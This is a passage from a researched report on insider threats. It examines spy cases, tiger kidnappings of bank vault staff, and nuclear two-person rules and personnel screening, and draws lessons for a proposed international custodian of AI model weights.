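The Soviets guarded Walker's identity better than the Navy guarded its keys. Only a handful of KGB officers worked on the case. Smith notes that Yurchenko learned about Walker only because the KGB asked him to investigate how the Americans had caught Walker. Yurchenko defected soon after the KGB gave him this information.

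### The reforms

Within weeks, Navy Secretary John Lehman announced that the Navy would cut the number of people with access to classified material, start random briefcase checks, and have commanders personally evaluate their security officers. A commission under General Richard Stilwell then reviewed security practices across the Defense Department. One result was a research centre that studies why trusted people betray secrets.

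The reform most relevant to Walker's case was two-person integrity, the rule that nobody may be alone with top-secret keys. *Two-Person Integrity*, a section of a Navy training course, says that two authorised people must be present whenever someone handles the keys. Containers must have two combination locks, and no one person may have both combinations. A veteran who commented on a blog post by Schneier (2005), a security expert, recalled that two-person control arrived after Walker's arrest and was hard to staff. His recollection is weak evidence, but the difficulty is plausible, since handling keys on a night watch now took two sailors instead of one.

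The second important change was electronic distribution. From the 1990s the NSA and the armed services increasingly replaced printed key lists with keys that travel encrypted and are loaded into the cipher machine from a small device. With the most protective versions, nobody between the NSA and the machine sees a readable key. A hardware security module would protect a key share in the same way.

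| Reform | What it would have stopped | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two people present with keys | Walker or Whitworth photographing lists alone | Two custodians working together, and Michael's documents, which were not keys |
| Encrypted electronic keys | Photographing lists anywhere on their way to the machine | Theft of decrypted messages, and corrupt staff where the keys are made |
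| Fewer people with access | Some of the ring's other sources, perhaps | Walker, whose job required access |
| Random briefcase checks | Some of the paper he carried to his room | A roll of film in a pocket |
| Clearance renewals sent directly between offices | The forged renewal | A real but cursory investigation |

Two-person integrity works only if the second person is honest. Walker's success in recruiting friends and family suggests that the second person could be recruited too, although none of his recruits ever shared a key safe with him. To defeat a two-person rule, he would have had to recruit whoever the Navy put on his watch, and each attempt would have risked a report. That risk may be smaller than it seems, since his daughter Laura refused him in 1979 and did not report him for five years. A treaty custodian could make conspiracy harder by pairing people from rival states and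 requiring staff to report any approach, including one they turned down.

### Who spies, and why

The research centre set up after the Walker case has since kept a database of American spies. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used it to study 209 people who committed espionage or related offences, grouped by when they started. Coders used published sources to choose each person's main motive, a judgement Herbig admits was subjective.

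| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74) | Began 1990–2015 (67) | All 209 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 49% |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 25% |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 13% |
| Pleasing someone else | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9% |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2% |

Coercion was a primary or secondary motive for 11 people, or about 5%. Herbig identifies two common methods, both from the early Cold War. Communist governments threatened people's relatives in Eastern Europe, or handlers threatened to reveal that someone was gay. The first method lost its force when the Iron Curtain fell, and the second as American attitudes changed. Herbig adds that terrorist groups could use violence to coerce people in new ways.

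Spies who are caught have an obvious incentive to say that someone forced them, so the low number is probably not due to spies hiding coercion. But the study cannot include people who gave in to a threat and were never discovered, or people who reported a threat before doing anything wrong. It also covers Americans who mostly lived and worked at home. An international custodian would employ some people whose parents or children lived under a government that wanted the key, and the same kind of family tie made coercion possible in the early Cold War.

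Intelligence services also have practical reasons to prefer willing sources. Walker was useful because he kept delivering secrets for years, and a frightened source may confess or do the work badly. An attacker who needs a key share only once has much less reason to care how the holder feels afterwards.

Of the people for whom Herbig had this information, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited, 57 by foreign intelligence services and 30 by friends or relatives. A custodian that trained its staff only to spot approaches by foreign officers would therefore miss most cases like these. It would also have to watch for employees who, like Walker, go to the embassy unprompted.

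Divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as putting another country or cause before the United States, would be hard for an international custodian to screen for. American agencies can treat a strong attachment to another country as a warning sign, but the custodian could not, because everyone in it would be attached to some country, and a state may have nominated them for that reason. It would have to judge whether a person would break its rules for their government, and an investigator cannot learn this from a passport or a list of foreign relatives.

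### Background and financial checks

Background investigations find past trouble, such as debts, crimes, drug use and false statements. They worked poorly on Walker partly because his record was good and his business problems were recent. They can also miss people who sell secrets after leaving, as former NSA employee Ronald Pelton did in the same period. He filed for bankruptcy in April 1979, resigned in July and approached the Soviets in 1980. He took no documents, but he had an exceptional memory and spent many hours describing the agency's work on Soviet codes. The KGB paid him $35,000. A custodian can cancel a departing holder's key share, but the person will still remember the building, the staff and the procedures.

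Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked against the Soviet intelligence services, should have been easier to find. He began selling the names of the agency's Soviet sources in 1985, and the Soviets executed several of them. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, though his government salary was about $70,000. A colleague reported his spending that year. Ames said his Colombian wife came from a rich family, and the CIA did not seriously test the claim for a long time. Investigators later matched his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, but the FBI did not arrest him until February 1994.

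Congress responded with a law that requires people with access to highly classified information to let the government examine their bank, credit and travel records. The consent continues for three years after their access ends, which would have covered Pelton.

Money is the most common motive, so financial checks are worth having. But Herbig could establish what 172 people were paid, and 94 of them received nothing. About half of those 94 were caught before anyone could pay them, and 24 acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country. One was Ben-Ami Kadish, an Army engineer who gave Israel about 150 classified documents between 1979 and 1985 without payment. The FBI arrested him in 2008, when he was in his eighties and long retired. A financial check would be no more likely to expose someone protecting a kidnapped relative than it was to expose Kadish.

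### Polygraphs

A polygraph records physical reactions, such as changes in heart rate, while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, concluded that the test is much better than chance but well short of perfect in investigations of specific events. Screening employees is harder because the questions are vague and nearly everyone tested is innocent.

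The council illustrated the problem with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect, which was better than it expected in practice.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 1 in 201 |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | about 1 in 20 |

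The strict setting catches most of the spies but puts about 1,600 loyal people under suspicion. The lenient setting clears nearly all of those people but also passes eight of the ten spies. Passing under the lenient setting is weak evidence of loyalty, because 8 of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or 1 in 1,245, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test.

A custodian would employ far fewer people, so it would have fewer false alarms to investigate. Suppose it had 100 staff and one of them was a spy. At the strict setting, the test would have an 80% chance of catching the spy, and about 16 loyal people would also fail. The custodian could investigate 17 people thoroughly. The politics might be harder, since every failure would cast doubt on a citizen of some member state. The council also found evidence that truthful people can react as liars do when others believe they are guilty. A loyal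 employee from a country that the rest of the staff distrusted might therefore be more likely to fail.

The more serious weakness is that foreign services can prepare their agents for the polygraph. Ames passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying, and his handlers mainly advised him to relax and get on well with the examiner. The council warned that techniques for fooling the test could undermine whatever value it had for screening, particularly against major threats with the resources to use them well.

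Polygraphs have been more useful when examiners had something specific to ask about. After his conviction, Pelton lied to officials trying to learn what he had told the KGB. When they showed him polygraph results that indicated deception, he told them the rest. The council accepts that testing can produce admissions and deter some people from spying, partly because people believe it works. It also warns that confidence in the test may lead managers to relax other precautions.

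Universal polygraph testing has met resistance even within one government. When the Reagan administration proposed polygraphs for everyone with access to sensitive intelligence, Secretary of State George Shultz threatened to resign if his department had to take part, and the plan collapsed. A treaty custodian would need several foreign ministries to accept such tests.

### Compartments and the people who run the computers

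Agencies also limit damage by dividing secrets into compartments and giving people access only to the ones their work requires. Computers weakened this protection, because someone has to maintain the systems that hold all the compartments.

Edward Snowden had that kind of job. He was a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii and copied a very large number of documents, many of them while working as a system administrator. He gave material to journalists in 2013. Unlike in the earlier cases, no spouse or Soviet defector alerted the authorities, and the NSA learned the extent of the breach only after he had left the country. Snowden says he acted to expose unlawful surveillance, and nobody has shown that he was paid, so financial checks were unlikely to flag him.

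The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for system administrators within weeks. He later said that the agency would cut its roughly 1,000 administrators by around 90%. The Navy had introduced a two-person rule for key lists after Walker, but applying one to computers proved harder. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the NSA had not fully implemented two-person access in its data centres and machine rooms, or effectively reduced the number of people with special access.

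Part of the difficulty is that a second person watching an administrator type may not understand what a command does, whereas they could see someone photographing a paper key list. A custodian of AI weights would need software that holds any large transfer until a second qualified person approves it. AI companies face the same problem with their own engineers.

### Continuous evaluation

Until recently, the US government reinvestigated people with top-secret clearances about every five years and people with secret clearances every ten. Someone could fall into debt or start meeting a foreign officer soon after one review and not be reviewed again for years. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, introduced continuous automated checks of criminal, financial, travel, terrorism and other records. An alert prompts an investigator to look at the case. The Defense Department had enrolled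 all its cleared staff by late 2021.

Automated checks did not expose Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who posted top-secret documents in an online chat group until the FBI arrested him in April 2023. His supervisors had noticed him reading intelligence he had no need to see and had warned him, but the Air Force's inspector general found that some of them deliberately failed to report what they knew to security officials. Walker's wife and daughter also knew things about him that were not in any database. In Herbig's study, tips accounted for about 28% of the known ways spies were caught, second only to surveillance.

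By 2025 the government was extending continuous checks to federal employees in positions of trust that require no clearance. The computer system behind the reform, which the Pentagon had first planned to finish in 2019, was not due until 2027. President Trump loosened vetting for White House staff on his first day back in office in January 2025, ordering immediate top-secret clearances of up to six months for those whose investigations were unfinished. That year the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security used polygraphs to look for employees who had leaked to the press. This is closer to the specific questioning that the National Research Council found more defensible than general screening.

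An international custodian could not simply copy continuous evaluation, because it would need a live connection to police, credit and border records in every country that supplied staff, and a government could withhold an alert about its own agent. The checks would also miss a key holder whose family had just been threatened, because they look for signs of change such as new debts, an arrest or unexplained travel.

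## The Northern Bank and Securitas robberies: vault staff whose families were held hostage

Robbers in Britain and Ireland have often gained access to vaults by threatening the families of people who work there. Police call this tiger kidnapping, because the criminals stalk their victims first. The UK's National Crime Agency includes cases where the criminals only claim to hold a hostage. In Belfast in December 2004, a gang coerced two Northern Bank officials and took about £26.5 million. In Tonbridge, Kent, in February 2006, another gang seized the manager of a Securitas cash depot with his wife and child, and stole almost £53 million.

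### How banks stop one person from opening a vault

The basic rule is dual control, meaning that a vault opens only with two keys or two halves of a combination, and no employee has both. In a key-sharing scheme, this is a threshold of two. A bank usually has several keyholders, and a rota decides which of them are on duty.

A time lock keeps the door shut outside set hours, even to someone with the keys. A time-delay lock opens only after a set wait, typically some minutes, from when someone enters a valid code. The delay discourages armed robbers who burst in during the day, because they would have to wait while the police are on their way.

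Banks also limit how much cash a branch may keep and send the rest to a depot, which reduces losses at branches but puts a lot of money in a few buildings. Many give staff a duress signal, such as a code that appears to work normally while alerting a control room. Some give one of the keys or codes to a separate firm, so that branch staff can't open the safe alone.

These measures work well against a dishonest clerk or an armed robber with little time. Kidnappers can get around them by sending in an honest employee with a valid key and waiting all day for the lock to open.

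### Belfast, December 2004

On the evening of Sunday 19 December, armed men took over the homes of Chris Ward and Kevin McMullan, who both held keys to the vault at the Northern Bank's headquarters. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears* reports the prosecution's account. The intruders put a gun to McMullan's head, told him they would kill his wife Karen if he disobeyed, and drove her away. Others stayed with Ward's family while the gang took Ward to McMullan's house. Ward recalled in The Irish Times' *Northern Bank man tells of ordeal* that the men questioned his colleague at length about the bank's security.

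On Monday both men worked at the bank through the afternoon and evening. Ward went out more than once, but neither raised the alarm. After closing time they loaded cash into a van, which made two trips. According to the Southeast Missourian's *A perfect crime*, no member of the gang went inside. Anyone watching would have seen two authorized employees.

Dual control relies on the second keyholder to refuse or report when the first does something wrong. Here the gang had given both the same reason to obey. The root key's operator multiplies each person's chance of dishonesty, but that doesn't measure the risk when attackers choose both keyholders and visit both homes on the same night. With a second keyholder, the attackers have a second house to watch and need more people to guard it. Tiger kidnappings have involved from three to about 20 offenders, according to *Eye of the tiger* (2008),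 an article in the security trade publication IFSEC Insider that draws on the consultancy Control Risks.

McMullan had attended a lecture on kidnapping the week before. The intruders knew about it and told him to forget what he had learned. Staff can't safely use a duress procedure if the kidnappers know how it works, so a custodian would have to guard the details of its training as carefully as its codes.

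Prosecutors argued that someone inside the bank had helped the gang and accused Ward, claiming that he had changed the rota at the last minute to put himself on duty with McMullan. The case collapsed after a month, when it emerged that other people could have known who held the keys, and the judge found Ward not guilty. The Irish Times' *Trial for £26.5m robbery collapses* reports that the bank had dismissed him and that, according to his solicitor, the police had held him longer than anyone else in Northern Ireland's history. The police blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied it. No court has convicted anyone of the robbery itself.

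A coerced keyholder and a willing accomplice may do the same things during a theft, and investigators may never tell them apart. If the keyholder worked for an international custodian, suspicion would also fall on their government. A keyholder who expected to be treated as a traitor might not report a threat even after the immediate danger had passed.

The Northern Bank printed its own banknotes and announced soon after the robbery that it would replace them, which made the £16.5 million in stolen new notes much harder to spend. The custodian of an AI model could not withdraw a stolen copy this way.

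### Tonbridge, February 2006

The security company Securitas ran the Tonbridge depot, which stored banknotes for the Bank of England. On 21 February, men posing as police officers stopped its manager, Colin Dixon, on his way home. Securitas had trained him to vary his route and to stay in his car if the police pulled him over, but he got out. He later told the Old Bailey that he had no reason to doubt the men were real officers, according to KentOnline. The gang then seized his wife and child from their home.

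In the early hours the gang took Dixon to the depot. Gary Barclay, who was four months into the job, was working in the control room. He let Dixon in and, when he noticed a "policeman" with him, assumed that something had happened elsewhere on the site, according to his evidence as reported in KentOnline's *Securitas depot worker* (2007). Dixon told the employee at the gate to cooperate because the robbers had his wife and child. He let the other vehicles in and moved colleagues away from the alarms, fearing that one would go off and panic the gang. The robbers tied up 14 employees, according to The Independent, and nobody raised the alarm until the robbers had gone.

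The Belfast gang coerced each keyholder separately. In Tonbridge the gang held one employee's family, and his colleagues let the robbers work partly to protect that family. *Eye of the tiger* says that when staff share control of a safe, kidnappers deliberately look for someone who can persuade the others. The same could happen to key holders who meet in one room. If one of them says that kidnappers have her son, her five colleagues may find it very hard to refuse. Holders who vote separately, from different countries, would not have to face her and would have more chance to call the police before voting.

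Dixon's rank also mattered, because a newcomer was unlikely to question why the person in charge had come back at night. If a custodian's director can tell the guards whom to admit, a kidnapper can get in by coercing the director alone.

The gang had help from Emir Hysenaj, an agency worker who had started at the depot a few months before. He filmed the inside with a hidden camera, though he could not have opened the vault for them. According to KentOnline's *Planning of £53m raid 'took up to seven months'* (2007), the robbers also spied on Dixon's home. A custodian would therefore need to vet its cleaners and contractors, and look for people watching its staff, as suspected terrorists watched a Belgian nuclear official in 2015.

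The Securitas robbers left behind nearly £154 million, about three-quarters of the cash, because it didn't fit in their vehicle, the court heard (KentOnline, *Securitas raiders 'left £154m behind at depot'*, 2007). A model's weights would fit in a bag, so a custodian would have to limit how much a thief could take by other means, such as the caps on outgoing data in the *SL5 Standard*. Courts later convicted several of the robbers, including Hysenaj. Kent Police announced in February 2026 that more than £30 million was still missing.

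### What the industry changed

After these robberies, security advisers paid more attention to what they called the human "key". *Eye of the tiger* concluded from past cases that time locks and dual control on the premises worked less well against kidnappers than against other criminals. It recommended a clear duress procedure and remote control by two or three people, so that someone in another building has to approve the opening.

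The advice on guards would have helped in Tonbridge. Contract guards should answer to a manager at their own company, so that a coerced site manager cannot give them orders. Professional Security's *Tiger kidnap warning*, which summarises the Control Risks report, adds that guards commonly have no codes or keys to the cash areas. The staff most at risk should have monitored alarms at home or on their person, stronger doors and locks, and advice about what they reveal online. Employers should also share information with the police, because kidnappers are easiest to stop while they are still watching their targets.

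It is unclear how many of these measures banks adopted. *Eye of the tiger* reported in 2008 that many businesses still depended on a single person. Control Risks sells security advice, and neither article has figures showing that the measures reduced kidnappings.

Irish police and banks agreed detailed protocols, but that did not ensure that banks followed them. In February 2009 a gang held a young employee's girlfriend and two other people hostage and made him take €7.6 million from a Bank of Ireland cash centre in Dublin. The justice minister, Dermot Ahern, criticised the bank for ignoring established protocols. An institution may go many years without a kidnapping, and its staff then have to carry out the procedure correctly on the first attempt.

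Staff were still told to protect life first. Barclay remembered a poster at the depot telling employees not to be heroes. That is sensible for cash, which banks can insure, but harder to apply to an AI model that could cause serious harm. Even so, a custodian that told its key holders to let their children die would probably find few volunteers, and it would be unwise to rely on them. It could instead tell holders to comply and make sure that one person's compliance isn't enough to unlock the model.

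Most victims of such kidnappings do not return to their place of work, according to *Tiger kidnap warning*. A custodian that lost a blocking group this way could not use its key, so it would need vetted substitutes ready.

### How often it happens

The available counts come from different bodies and do not all measure the same thing.

| Place and period | Cases | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
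| UK, 2001 | 7 | Reported kidnappings |
| UK, 2006 | 20 | Reported kidnappings |
| Northern Ireland, from 2004 | 55 | Kidnap robberies, including attempts |
| Ireland, 2005–2008 | 7 | Recorded incidents over four years |
| Ireland, 2009 | 6 | Recorded incidents |
| Ireland, 2010 to 14 November | 5 | Incidents at financial institutions |
| Ireland, 2012 | 1 | Firms signed up to the protocols |
| Ireland, 2013 to 19 November | 2 | Firms signed up to the protocols |

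The UK figures are from *Eye of the tiger*, which calls the change a 100% increase, though the number almost tripled. It adds that the true number of attempts is higher because gangs abandon many plans while still watching their targets. Professional Security's undated article *Normal NI* attributes the Northern Irish figure to the police, who had charged about 35 people, ten of whom had been convicted.

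The Irish counts come from ministers' answers in parliament, the Oireachtas. An answer in May 2010 gave the figures for 2005 to 2009 (Oireachtas, 2010), and another that November added the first ten and a half months of 2010 (Oireachtas, 2010). The figures for 2012 and 2013 are from Oireachtas (2013).

The fall after 2010 is consistent with the protocols working, but the evidence is weak. The later figures cover only firms that had signed up, and the numbers are so small that the arrest of one active gang could explain the fall. The protocols were also already in place in November 2009 (Oireachtas, 2009), and at least five more kidnappings followed in 2010. Gangs could also choose targets other than banks. In 2015, a gang carried out a tiger kidnapping involving a cash van at Dublin Airport, according to The Journal's *There were 25% more kidnappings in Ireland last year*.

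The Journal's *Five-year crime stats show significant rise in tiger kidnappings* reports an increase from 74 to 146 between 2005 and 2009, but those figures cover all kidnapping and related offences. Six of the 146 offences in 2009 were tiger kidnappings, or about 4%.

### Does it help if staff cannot open the vault?

The case for removing local control is that it should make staff safer, because nobody gains by threatening a person who cannot open the vault. Kidnappers seem to choose people for their access. *Eye of the tiger* reports that supervisors, clerks and office managers who regularly handle money are at greater risk than senior executives, who are less likely to be able to provide it. Gangs also needed the employee with them, since those that took information from an employee and went in without that person mostly failed.

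A rule that no holder can act alone deters kidnappers only if they know about it. Gangs that watch a target for months learn a lot, but they also make mistakes. The Tonbridge robbers had an inside man and still brought a vehicle too small for the cash. A holder whose powers had been taken away in secret would be unable to open the vault and unable to prove this to the kidnappers. The custodian should therefore publish the rule, but could keep names and duty rotas private.

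Attackers may also turn to the remote control room staff who can still open the vault, and threaten their families. Attackers would find it harder to identify these staff and to coerce several at once, especially if shifts changed unpredictably and the approvers worked in different places. But a custodian that moved all its control to one remote office would mostly move the risk there.

Control Risks expected kidnappers to turn from banks to supermarkets and other cash-rich businesses with weaker security. That would be a success for the banks, but it depends on thieves being able to get money elsewhere. An intelligence service that wanted one particular AI model could not switch targets in this way. It would keep looking for the next person in the chain, so the protection has to hold at every step. Kidnappers know that many cryptocurrency holders, by contrast, can transfer a fortune from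 home by themselves.

### A delay longer than a kidnapping

A 15-minute time-delay lock would not have stopped either gang. In Belfast the robbers held Ward's family for about 24 hours, and in Tonbridge the gang left just over eight hours after abducting Dixon. To prevent such a robbery, a delay would have to last longer than kidnappers can hide their hostages.

Suppose, as an illustration, that there is a 20% chance each day that someone notices a captive household and calls the police, independently for each household. A gang holding one household would go unnoticed 80% of the time for a day and 21% of the time for a week. A gang holding six households would go unnoticed 26% of the time for a day, but only about 1 time in 12,000 (0.8⁴²) for a week. Kidnappers would work to lower the daily chance of being noticed, but combining a threshold with a delay clearly protects more than either does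 alone. A custodian could raise that chance by having someone outside the holder's workplace contact the family during the waiting period.

The delay would also make a duress signal more useful. A bank can let the vault open after a duress signal, because the police may catch the van. With model weights, the signal has to stop the decryption, and kidnappers who saw a refusal might harm the hostages. If every request waits a week, a cancelled request looks the same as a genuine one until the week is over, and the police have that time to find the family. Nobody should be able to shorten the wait, because anyone who could would become the next target. However, the model would be unavailable in any emergency that lasted less than a week.

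Delay is much less effective against threats that don't require hiding a hostage. A gang can tell a holder that it knows where his daughter goes to school, and repeat the threat for as long as necessary. A government can openly arrest a holder's parents on an ordinary charge and keep them in prison for months. To withstand that pressure, a custodian would need enough holders whose families live beyond that government's reach.

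## Nuclear weapons: the two-person rule and the screening of those who apply it

The United States does not let one person work alone on a nuclear weapon, and it screens everyone who works on one. Its armed forces have applied both safeguards for decades, at times to more than 100,000 people. Their records give some idea of how often a screened person turns out to be unfit, and how often colleagues know and do not report it.

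### Two people, each able to recognise a wrong act

The Department of Defense's 1996 safety rules require at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Both must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task and must understand its safety and security requirements.

Under the two-person rule, someone who cannot tell maintenance from tampering when a technician opens a weapon doesn't count as the second person. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), the manual for the screening system, defines "technical knowledge" as enough to misuse a weapon in a way that could go unnoticed during normal work. An expert paired with a novice could do this undetected. The NSA faced a similar difficulty when it tried to pair its system administrators after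 Snowden's leaks.

### Locks, launch crews and guards

Many American weapons also contain a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the code. Commanders keep the codes elsewhere and release them with an authorised order. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly out of concern that an ally might seize the weapons. A host country that took the bunker would still have lacked the code, whereas the internet's root key has no such protection from its host country.

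A coded lock gives little protection if its code is not secret. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that in the 1970s the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force denied it.

Launching a land-based missile takes more than one pair of people. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) describes the arrangement at the time. Even after the authorisation code arrived, four officers in two underground capsules had to decide individually to launch, and any other capsule could send a command to stop the launch. By contrast, if six of nine holders of key shares agree to decrypt a model, the other three cannot stop them. A custodian could let one objection pause a request and require four objections to cancel it, so that a single holder could delay the use of the model but not block it.

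Abrams found weaker protection on submarines. The Navy had no coded locks on its missiles, and a captain and several officers could have launched them without authorization from above. Later in the 1990s, the Navy reportedly began requiring a crew to have a code from outside to reach a launch key. China, as far as Abrams could tell, had no coded locks either. It stored warheads apart from missiles and relied on the two hours a crew would have needed to prepare a launch.

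Armed guards mainly stop people from stealing a weapon, but they can also be the thieves. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

| Safeguard | One person coerced | Both people coerced |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Holds if the other recognises the wrong act and resists or reports it | Fails |
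| Coded lock | Holds if the coerced person doesn't know the code | Holds if neither knows the code |
| Launch by two capsules | Holds, because the other officer must also act | Holds, because another capsule must act and others can stop the launch |
| Armed guards | May stop the weapon from leaving | May stop it, unless the removal looks authorised |

The Northern Bank robbers defeated dual control by coercing both keyholders. The nuclear safeguards that would survive the same attack depend on someone elsewhere, whom the attackers would also have to find and coerce.

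These safeguards may weaken in a crisis. Abrams warned that commanders might release codes early to avoid delay, and noted that the rules of the time described screening as a peacetime program that might be impractical in war. A custodian's emergency rule would carry the same risk.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

The screening system covers people according to what they could do to a weapon. A "critical" position involves control of launch codes, the ability to cause a launch, or both access to a weapon and technical knowledge. A "controlled" position involves guarding weapons or having access without that knowledge. Cooks and clerks without access are outside the program. The agency worker who filmed the Securitas depot for the robbers could not open the vault, so a custodian that used the same criteria would miss people like him.

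Before certifying someone, the responsible officer checks several things:

- a background investigation completed within the last five years, at top-secret level for critical positions and secret level for controlled ones
- medical and mental health records, which a medical officer reviews
- personnel files
- a drug test
- a personal interview

The department then expects the officer to observe the person frequently. It repeats the background investigation every five years and gives random polygraph tests to people in certain command-and-control posts. If an officer cannot watch someone routinely, other checks have to make up for it, such as extra interviews and reviews of credit and criminal records. Most key holders living in their own countries would be among those an officer could not watch routinely.

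Everyone in the program must report anything about themselves or a colleague that might affect reliability. Warning signs include debt, unexplained wealth and secrets that could expose someone to blackmail. A threat to someone's family would also have to be reported. The officer can suspend a person without accusing them of anything, at first for up to three months, and can extend the suspension to a year. A custodian could protect a threatened holder by suspending their key share in the same way, because kidnappers gain nothing from a share that no longer works. But the holder would have to trust the custodian enough to report the threat.

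People whose investigation is unfinished can work under an interim certification, but two of them may not form a pair. A custodian could likewise avoid pairing two new staff members, or two people from the same country.

Parts of the system would not transfer to an international body. The manual requires "allegiance to the United States", which such a body could not demand of its staff. It could ask for allegiance to itself instead, but could not expect everyone to mean it. The reliability decision also belongs to one commander, with a more senior official reviewing removals, and member states would probably fight over who filled the commander's role.

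The arrangement for NATO allies whose personnel have access to American nuclear weapons may be a closer model. The department requires those countries to run their own equivalent programs and does not give their personnel access to its command-and-control systems. A treaty could similarly set a common standard and let each state screen its own citizens. But the United States can withhold the codes from an ally whose screening it doubts, whereas a key share could not be withheld from a state entitled to it.

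Other nuclear powers relied on different methods in 1991. Britain had no special screening for its nuclear personnel, according to Abrams, and France re-examined its own twice a year. In the Soviet Union, ethnic Russians were about half the population but held most of the sensitive nuclear posts. An international custodian could not reserve its posts for one trusted nationality.

### How many people the program removed

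Abrams compiled the department's yearly reports for 1975 to 1990.

| Year | People in the program | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1987 | 94,321 | 2,524 | 2.7% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the 16 years the armed forces removed about 66,000 people, an average of 4% a year. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of removals. Mental, physical or character traits made up 20%, followed by courts-martial and other serious legal trouble (16%), poor attitude (15%), alcohol (11%) and negligence (8%). Abrams attributes most of the decline to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981.

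The 1990 figure doesn't support his conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. The 1,900 were people the program found and removed over a year, and some had only a poor attitude. The number of unfit people it missed could be higher or lower than that.

None of the six reasons is disloyalty or coercion. The figures measure ordinary unreliability among soldiers, many of them young, and a custodian that hired experienced professionals would probably have fewer drug cases. But even at a rate of 3% a year, a custodian with 40 staff would still expect to remove about one person a year, with a 70% chance of removing at least one. If it had nine key holders, it would have a 24% chance of losing at least one of them in a given year.

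If six of nine holders must act together to use the model, four can block it by refusing, but only three are needed once another holder is suspended. An attacker who wanted to block the model could therefore try to get holders suspended by planting drugs or spreading rumours, without coercing anyone. Each state would also have to accept that the custodian could sometimes reject its nominee.

Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether the screening works. The Pentagon could see a trend among tens of thousands of people. A custodian with 40 staff and a true removal rate of 3% a year would have no removals in about 30% of years, so it could learn little from one such year. Five in a row would happen by chance only about once in 440 five-year periods, and could mean that the staff were unusually reliable or that nobody was reporting problems.

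### Colleagues who kept quiet

At the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, 1,024 certified people handled about 1,700 nuclear weapons. In January 1989 Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself in a guard tower there. For weeks he had talked of suicide, stuck a threaded needle into his arms and told people he was the reincarnation of a dead Vietnam soldier, but nobody had reported him. A year later Shyam Drizpaul, a submarine technician whose job involved firing missiles, killed two crewmates, a pawnshop clerk and then himself. According to Abrams, the Navy found that people had known about his heavy drinking, his unregistered handgun and his claim to be a trained assassin, but the information never reached his superiors.

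In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to a monthly proficiency test. Investigators found the evidence in text messages while looking into drug possession. The Air Force suspended 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers, some for cheating and others for knowing about it and staying silent. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores to judge officers, so officers felt they needed 100%. In March the Air Force removed nine commanders at the base, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

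If the 92 had been spread at random across two-person crews, both officers would have been among them in about 23% of crews. Cheating on a test is far less serious than launching a missile without orders, and there is no sign that anyone considered a launch. But the officers were under the same pressure from the same commanders, so their failures were not independent, which made this a common-cause compromise even without an attacker.

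In March 2016, the Air Force announced that it was investigating 14 airmen from the force that guarded the missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. Courts-martial later convicted six of using or distributing LSD. The screening program's rules permanently exclude anyone who has ever used a drug that can cause flashbacks, but the armed forces had dropped LSD from their routine tests in 2006 because so few people tested positive. The group was discovered after one member made a mistake on social media. Nobody accused the airmen of taking drugs on duty. Each had a reason to protect the others, since reporting a friend would have exposed his own drug use. It is unclear how many people outside the group knew.

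Civilian nuclear workers have also failed to report suspicious behaviour by colleagues. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen arrested in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda, had worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim colleagues infidels and told some members of his union to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report such behaviour, but apparently none of the union members did.

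Bunn and Sagan attribute such silence mainly to incentives. Before Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, he had openly defended suicide bombers. Removing him would have required a long and awkward procedure, and his superiors knew he would soon move to another base. They gave him positive reviews, a practice nicknamed "packaged for export". A government could get rid of a difficult official in the same way, by giving them a warm reference and nominating them to an international custodian.

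The guide also cites research on insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% of whom had worried supervisors or colleagues beforehand. Warning signs therefore usually exist, but a custodian can't use this figure to estimate how many false alarms to expect without also knowing how many people behave in worrying ways and never harm anyone.

### Two unsolved cases in Belgium

On 5 August 2014 someone opened a valve at Doel 4, a nuclear reactor near Antwerp, and drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the turbine. The turbine overheated and the reactor shut down automatically. The damage was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, but repairs kept the reactor out of service until December and cost more than €100 million.

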